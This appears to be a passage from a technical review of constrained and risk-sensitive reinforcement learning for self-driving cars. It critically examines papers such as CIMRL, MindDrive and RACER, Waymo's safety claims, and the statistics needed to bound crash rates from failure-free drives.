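When several agents share a safety limit, an error in one agent's observations can endanger the others. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied teams of trained agents that cooperate under such limits. They altered the observations of a randomly chosen part of the team, within a fixed range. They gave the adversary knowledge of the algorithms and the full state of the system, which makes this a worst-case test.

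The attack raised the safety cost substantially more than earlier observation attacks did across several benchmarks and learning algorithms, while the task reward stayed near its normal level. The benchmarks simulate cooperating agents, so these safety costs do not translate into crash rates for cars.

Agents with correct observations can partly compensate for the others, for example by moving out of the way, but Zhu and colleagues designed their attack to remain effective despite this. They also prove an upper bound on the added cost that grows with the square of the number of affected agents but only in proportion to the size of the errors. The actual cost may grow more slowly, but the bound suggests that in a fleet of cooperating cars, a small fault shared by many vehicles could be worse than a large fault in one. A faulty software update could cause such a shared fault without any adversary.

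## Evidence from recorded traffic and physical vehicles

Nearly all the tests so far used computer-generated traffic. Researchers have also tried constrained and risk-sensitive policies in recorded traffic and on physical vehicles, but none of the studies below shows that a constraint makes a full-size car crash less often.

### Choosing from a menu of trajectories

*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving method developed at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. The method combines Recovery RL with imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded human driving. At each decision, a motion generator proposes a set of trajectories. The generator can be an imitation model, a conventional planner or both. A task critic and a risk critic score every trajectory, and a policy picks one.

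Choosing from a short list of trajectories is easier to learn than steering and accelerating freely, and the car tends to drive more like a person. But the policy can't be safer than the safest trajectory on the list.

The paper describes the task policy's choice of trajectory in two different ways. In the earlier merge example, the risk threshold is 0.1. Merging ahead of an approaching car has a task value of 10 and a risk of 0.30, merging behind it has 8 and 0.08, and stopping has 2 and 0.01. According to the caption of the overview figure, the task policy selects only from trajectories that pass the risk check, so the car merges behind or stops. According to the equations and pseudocode, the task policy may pick any candidate trajectory, including merging ahead, whenever at least one candidate passes. In both versions, a recovery policy trained to minimize risk takes over when no trajectory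 passes.

The version in the equations depends on objective suppression to discourage risky choices. CIMRL divides the task value by a function that rises in steps:

$$\exp\big(\tau\,\lfloor Q_{\text{risk}}/\rho\rfloor\big).$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so small errors in a low risk estimate usually have no effect. With ρ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the value of merging ahead falls from 10 to about 0.5, while the other two values don't change. The task policy learns to choose trajectories with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values, so the probability of merging ahead falls from 88% to about 0.06%. This makes the risky merge unlikely but still allows it. The paper doesn't report its values for ρ, τ or the risk threshold.

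### Multi-step targets

Ordinary bootstrapping carries news of a collision back by one step per update. Booher and colleagues use Tree Backup, an older algorithm that starts at the end of a stored drive and works backwards. For the task critic, the target is

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma\Big[\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,G_{t+1}+\sum_{a\ne a_{t+1}}\pi(a\mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a)\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the suppressed task value. The first term in the brackets follows what happened on the stored drive, and the second uses the critic's estimates for the trajectories the car didn't choose. Each is weighted by the current policy's probabilities.

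The same idea can be applied to risk, carrying the cost of a collision back many steps at once. Suppose a collision with a cost of 1 happens five steps later, and the current policy would repeat each of the five choices in between with probability 0.9. Without discounting, the collision adds $0.9^5=0.59$ to the target. If the probability of repeating each choice is 0.5, the collision adds only 0.03, because the current policy would probably not reach it.

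However, the printed formula for the risk target doesn't work this way. If the critic's current estimate for an action is at or below the threshold, the target contains only the immediate cost. Suppose a trajectory leads to a crash three seconds later and the critic's risk estimate for it is zero. The immediate cost is also zero, so the estimate stays at zero and the critic never learns to predict the crash. The formula may be misprinted, because the stated aim is to ignore costs after the first failure, as Recovery RL does.

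A related problem is that the pseudocode records costs only while the recovery policy is in control, and the risk critic trains on those records. If the critic fails to predict a crash, the task policy is in control when it happens, so the crash never enters the critic's training data. The code behind the experiments may differ from the paper on both points.

### CIMRL on Waymax

Waymax is a simulator built on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. Booher and colleagues used MTR, a published imitation model that predicts trajectories, as the motion generator. The policy made two decisions per second.

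| Method | Average distance from the recorded path | Collisions | Off-road violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most likely trajectory | 29.9 m | 41.3% | 14.2% |
| MTR, random choice by probability | 30.8 m | 43.3% | 15.4% |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 0.6 m | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| CIMRL | 1.6 m | 16.8% | 21.7% |

CIMRL had far fewer collisions than MTR alone, but it left the road about one and a half times as often. The paper calls CIMRL's off-road rate "competitive". If the percentages are shares of scenes, CIMRL collided, left the road, or did both in 22% to 38% of them, depending on how often both happened in the same scene.

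The risk critic probably doesn't account for most of the reduction in collisions, because SAC had no separate safety mechanism and its collision rate was only 1.3 percentage points higher than CIMRL's. Even this small difference may have another cause, since CIMRL, unlike SAC, chooses from a menu. The paper doesn't test CIMRL without its risk critic or recovery policy, or report how much the results varied between training runs.

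MTR was also a weak baseline for this test. Small errors in the car's heading accumulated and rotated MTR's goal points off the road, so the car ended up about 30 metres from the recorded path on average. Booher and colleagues attribute CIMRL's remaining violations to the same errors. These errors can't explain why SAC left the road even more often, since SAC presumably controlled the car directly instead of using MTR's trajectories.

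### A "real world" test without a road

Booher and colleagues trained their policy on hundreds of thousands of real and synthetic scenes and tested it on 30,000 scenes selected to be difficult. The results in their second table come from simulation, although its heading is "real world".

| Method | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CIMRL choosing from imitation trajectories | 82.22% | 54.54% |
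| CIMRL with hand-designed backup plans added | 87.64% | 16.98% |

The figures appear to be scaled to a baseline of 100, since a car is unlikely to collide in every scene and also get stuck in every scene. If so, CIMRL reduced collisions by 18% relative to the imitation model. The paper doesn't give the actual collision rates, so this could be a drop from 1% of scenes to 0.8%, or from 40% to 33%.

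The backup plans cut the number of stuck cars by more than two-thirds but raised collisions by about 7%. A car that keeps moving has more chances to hit something, so this may be the usual trade-off between safety and progress. Booher and colleagues also note that having more plans to choose from makes exploration harder.

The other road users didn't react to the car in training or testing. Suppose a recorded car follows 10 metres behind, and the policy drives 2 m/s slower than the original driver. After five seconds the recorded car hits the policy's car from behind, though a real driver would have slowed down. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likewise calls replayed traffic insufficient for testing, because it doesn't respond to what the car does.

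Such collisions can also distort the risk critic during training. Because of how the replay works, the critic may overestimate the risk of slowing down and then push the policy towards the recorded driver's speed, even where caution would be safer.

Booher and colleagues write that these simulations let them "confidently run policies trained with CIMRL on public roads". The paper shows that Nuro used the method on roads, but readers can't judge how safe it was there because Booher and colleagues don't report the mileage or the number of collisions and interventions by safety drivers.

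*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) also used recorded traffic, from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets. It gave the policy a model that predicts future violations. The predictions could raise the success rate and lower the cost by statistically significant amounts, and they made the policies more robust to noisy observations. But the benefit depended on the dataset and on the algorithm that trained the policy, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of a benefit on another.

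### One score for everything

CIMRL at least keeps task and risk separate. Many newer systems are end-to-end models, in which a single network turns camera images and navigation commands into a trajectory. Developers first train these models to imitate human driving, then improve them in a second stage called post-training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey this second stage. They divide it into four families: learning from a stronger teacher model, learning from comparisons between trajectories, reinforcement learning, and selecting among outputs while driving. None of their general formulas for these families contains a cost budget. For reinforcement learning, the objective is

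$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\lambda\,\Omega(\theta),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is a single score for a sampled trajectory. The λ here isn't a Lagrange multiplier on cost. It weights Ω, which typically measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version.

The score often comes from a benchmark and combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Some scores are gated, so a safety failure can cancel the points for everything else. This is stricter than a weighted sum, but it still doesn't set a limit on collisions. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.95 unless it ends in a collision, which happens 2% of the time and scores zero. Its expected score is about 0.93, so training favors it over a trajectory that scores 0.90 and never collides.

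According to Yang and colleagues, developers usually set the weights by hand and don't always report the gating rules. A model can then raise its total score by improving an easy component, so the score may rise even when the model becomes less safe. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting each component separately.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this stage, samples several trajectories for the same scene and rewards each one relative to the others. In the standard version, a trajectory's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the scores are similar, the group provides little information. With groups of eight and a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 per trajectory, only about one group in 1,250 contains a crash.

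Raising the crash penalty may not help even in those groups. If seven trajectories score 1 and the crash scores 0, the crash has an advantage of −2.6 and the others have +0.4. If the crash scores −100 instead, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty.

Developers therefore look for informative failures. SafeAlign-VLA, one of the methods in the survey, builds pairs of good and bad examples from risky scenes, and TakeAD learns from moments when a human had to take over. ReflectDrive searches the model's output for unsafe actions and replaces them, which is closer to a safety filter. These methods give the model more practice with dangerous situations, but none of them sets a safety limit that training has to meet.

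### MindDrive and the move to production cars

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindDrive*, provide a simple example of folding safety into one score. Their system uses a language model to choose among seven speed decisions and six path decisions. A second version of the same model turns the decision into a trajectory. Reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator trains the decisions with this reward:

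$$r_t=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the car reaches its destination}\\ -1 & \text{if a penalty event occurs}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty events are colliding, running a red light, ignoring a stop sign, and leaving the road or route. Each ends the drive, so missing a stop sign carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian.

Suppose one policy reaches its destination on 90% of drives and collides on the other 10%. A second policy reaches it on 75% and runs out of time on the other 25%, with no penalty events. Without discounting, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.75, so training favors the first policy despite its collisions.

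With only the collision penalty, the success rate rose from 49.3% after imitation to 50.7%. The score for emergency braking stayed the same, and the score for merging fell slightly. With all four penalties, the success rate reached 55.1%. Fu and colleagues don't report collisions separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether the collision penalty reduced them. They tested the system only in CARLA.

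*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has put a model of this type in its cars and that NVIDIA is bringing another to the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In older systems, according to the paper, a rule-based planner checked each navigation command against traffic lights and pedestrians before the car acted on it. An end-to-end model has to learn this judgment from data, though the production cars may still have separate safety checks.

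One model first predicts whether to follow an instruction immediately, follow it cautiously or override it, and then generates the action. On 150 simulated routes with unsafe instructions, it had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of an earlier model. Its safety decision is explicit, but a neural network still makes that decision, and nothing limits how often it can be wrong.

### RACER on a small physical car

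In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car to drive an outdoor figure-eight as fast as possible, using satellite positioning and motion sensors. The reward was the car's speed towards the next checkpoint. Because the car learned on the course itself, every mistake could cause a real crash or rollover.

RACER maximizes the CVaR of the return, which is the average return over the worst outcomes. It combines the predictions of an ensemble of distributional critics before calculating the CVaR, so one critic's prediction of a bad outcome can be enough to give an action a low value. Suppose four critics predict a return of 10 with certainty, while a fifth predicts a 50% chance of −10 and otherwise 10. The average prediction is 8. Calculating each critic's CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes and then averaging would give 6. But the combined distribution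 gives −10 a probability of 10%, so its CVaR is −10.

Combining the critics first is more cautious because the combined CVaR can never exceed the average of the separate CVaRs. The earlier formula for CVaR maximizes over a threshold $b$. The combined calculation uses one threshold for all critics, whereas the separate calculations use the threshold that gives the highest value for each critic.

RACER also limits the car's speed. The limit starts low and rises only while the critics predict that even the worst outcomes will be good. Training widens the spread of the critics' predictions for speeds above the limit, so that lack of data counts as risk. Early failures therefore tend to happen at low speed. The method requires the designer to know in advance that slow driving is reasonably safe.

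On the physical car, SAC failed four times during training, twice at more than 2 m/s. RACER failed twice, never above that speed. It was also faster at the end, at 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s for SAC. According to the paper's introduction, RACER cut failures by "more than half", but the table shows exactly half. If both methods were equally likely to fail, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time.

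The simulated results are stronger. The table shows rollovers over 250,000 training steps and the final speed, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Flat ground: rollovers | Flat ground: speed | Bumpy ground: rollovers | Bumpy ground: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.9 m/s | 363 | 4.2 m/s |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.9 m/s | 315 | 4.2 m/s |
| Risk critic that rejects actions | 245 | 5.9 m/s | 265 | 4.0 m/s |
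| RACER | 69 | 6.8 m/s | 100 | 4.6 m/s |
| RACER without uncertainty from limited data | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.6 m/s |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.9 m/s | 152 | 4.7 m/s |

The Lagrangian method reduced rollovers by only 5% on flat ground. Its multiplier can rise only after failures occur, while RACER avoids unfamiliar speeds from the start. The risk critic may have done poorly because it had no earlier data on failures. The same lack of data also hurt Recovery RL.

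In Stachowicz and Levine's experiments, fewer crashes came with higher speed, unlike in most of the driving simulations. They suggest that rare, extreme failures distort the critic, so avoiding these failures also makes the critic more accurate. Extreme caution still made the car much slower.

These counts are from training, and the paper doesn't measure how often the finished policy fails. Its stated aim is to reduce failures while learning a fast policy, not to enforce a true "safety constraint", which it says full-scale autonomous driving would need.

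### Constrained policies on full-size cars

Jiang and colleagues' emergency steering policy is the clearest example of a constrained policy on a full-size car. In the real-car test, it steered more gently than a conventional planner and controller, the only baseline. Because the test did not include the same policy trained without a constraint, the gentler steering could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the constraint.

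Yang and colleagues list several post-trained systems that have been tested on real vehicles or roads, including HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2. Such tests require a suitable vehicle, safety drivers and permits, which most university groups can't easily get. The results are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures differ.

Computing time is easy to measure, and it matters for safety because the car keeps moving while the policy computes. *Integrated Decision and Control* (2021) trains a policy to solve constrained driving problems and reports less than 10 milliseconds per step, during which a car at 20 m/s travels less than 0.2 metres. Alpamayo-R1, a much larger model in the survey, takes 99 milliseconds, during which the same car travels about 2 metres.

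### What developers say about deployed systems

Waymo runs driverless cars on public roads. According to its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving model is trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties. On the car, a separate validation layer checks the safety of the trajectories the model produces. Waymo doesn't say in the post whether training also uses a cost budget.

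According to Waymo's 2026 post, the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". This resembles the design that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2016, with hard constraints outside the learned policy. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. If learned parts help decide which trajectories pass, the check can also make errors from training. The post doesn't list the conditions it checks, so outsiders can't tell which of them are strictly hard constraints.

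Waymo also has a system called the Critic, which reviews driving in simulation and on the road and flags bad behavior. It evaluates drives rather than estimating future cost for the policy, so it isn't a risk critic in the sense used here.

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. The company's 2025 post claims that they had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. This is much more driving than in any study above, but the crash comparison reflects the whole system, including sensors, maps, the choice of where to operate, the driving model and the validation layer. Neither post reports how often the validation layer intervenes or what would happen without it.

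Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end model introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with companies that take that approach. Nuro advertises its autonomous miles without an at-fault incident, but that count excludes crashes caused by others and doesn't isolate the effect of a training method like CIMRL.

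### What failure-free drives can prove

Suppose a car completes $n$ independent drives without a failure, and the true probability of failure per drive is $p$. The chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0 .$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

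If the true failure probability were higher than this, the test would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 failure-free drives, failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 are both still plausible. The first would produce no failures in 1,000 drives about 90% of the time, and the second about 14%.

Failures raise the bound but don't make a test useless:

| Failures in n drives | 95% upper bound | Bound for 10,000 drives |
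|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.047% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.063% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.105% |

The same calculation works for miles. A developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that such crashes happen less than once in 100 million miles. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 470 million. If a type of crash has never happened in 200 million miles, its rate could still be as high as one in 67 million miles.

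The bound also requires the drives to be independent and to represent the traffic in which the car will operate. Suppose a car repeats ten routes 100 times each, and whether it fails depends only on the route. The 1,000 drives test only ten cases, so the bound is 26% instead of 0.3%. The sample is also small for rare scenes. If 1% of 10,000 drives include a left turn in dense traffic, the test has only 100 of them, and the policy could still crash on 3% of such turns.

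If a safety driver brakes before a likely collision, the drive ends without a crash but isn't evidence that the policy was safe. The developer has to count the intervention as a failure or reconstruct what would have happened without it.

The policy must also stay the same throughout the test. At 4 million miles a week, driving 300 million miles takes 75 weeks. Waymo describes a continuous cycle of retraining, so its 200 million miles combine many versions of the software. The total is good evidence about the company's process, but each version has driven only part of that distance.

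Road tests don't isolate the effect of a constraint, partly because they would require so many miles. By the same calculation as for simulated drives, distinguishing one crash per million miles from two takes about 24 million miles with each policy. The developer would also have to let the policy without the constraint drive on public roads, knowing that it might be more dangerous.

It would be safer to let both policies propose trajectories in the same traffic and count how often an onboard check rejects each policy's proposals. Rejections should be far more common than crashes, so the comparison would need fewer miles. But it would measure safety only by the check's criteria, so it would miss any danger the check can't detect.
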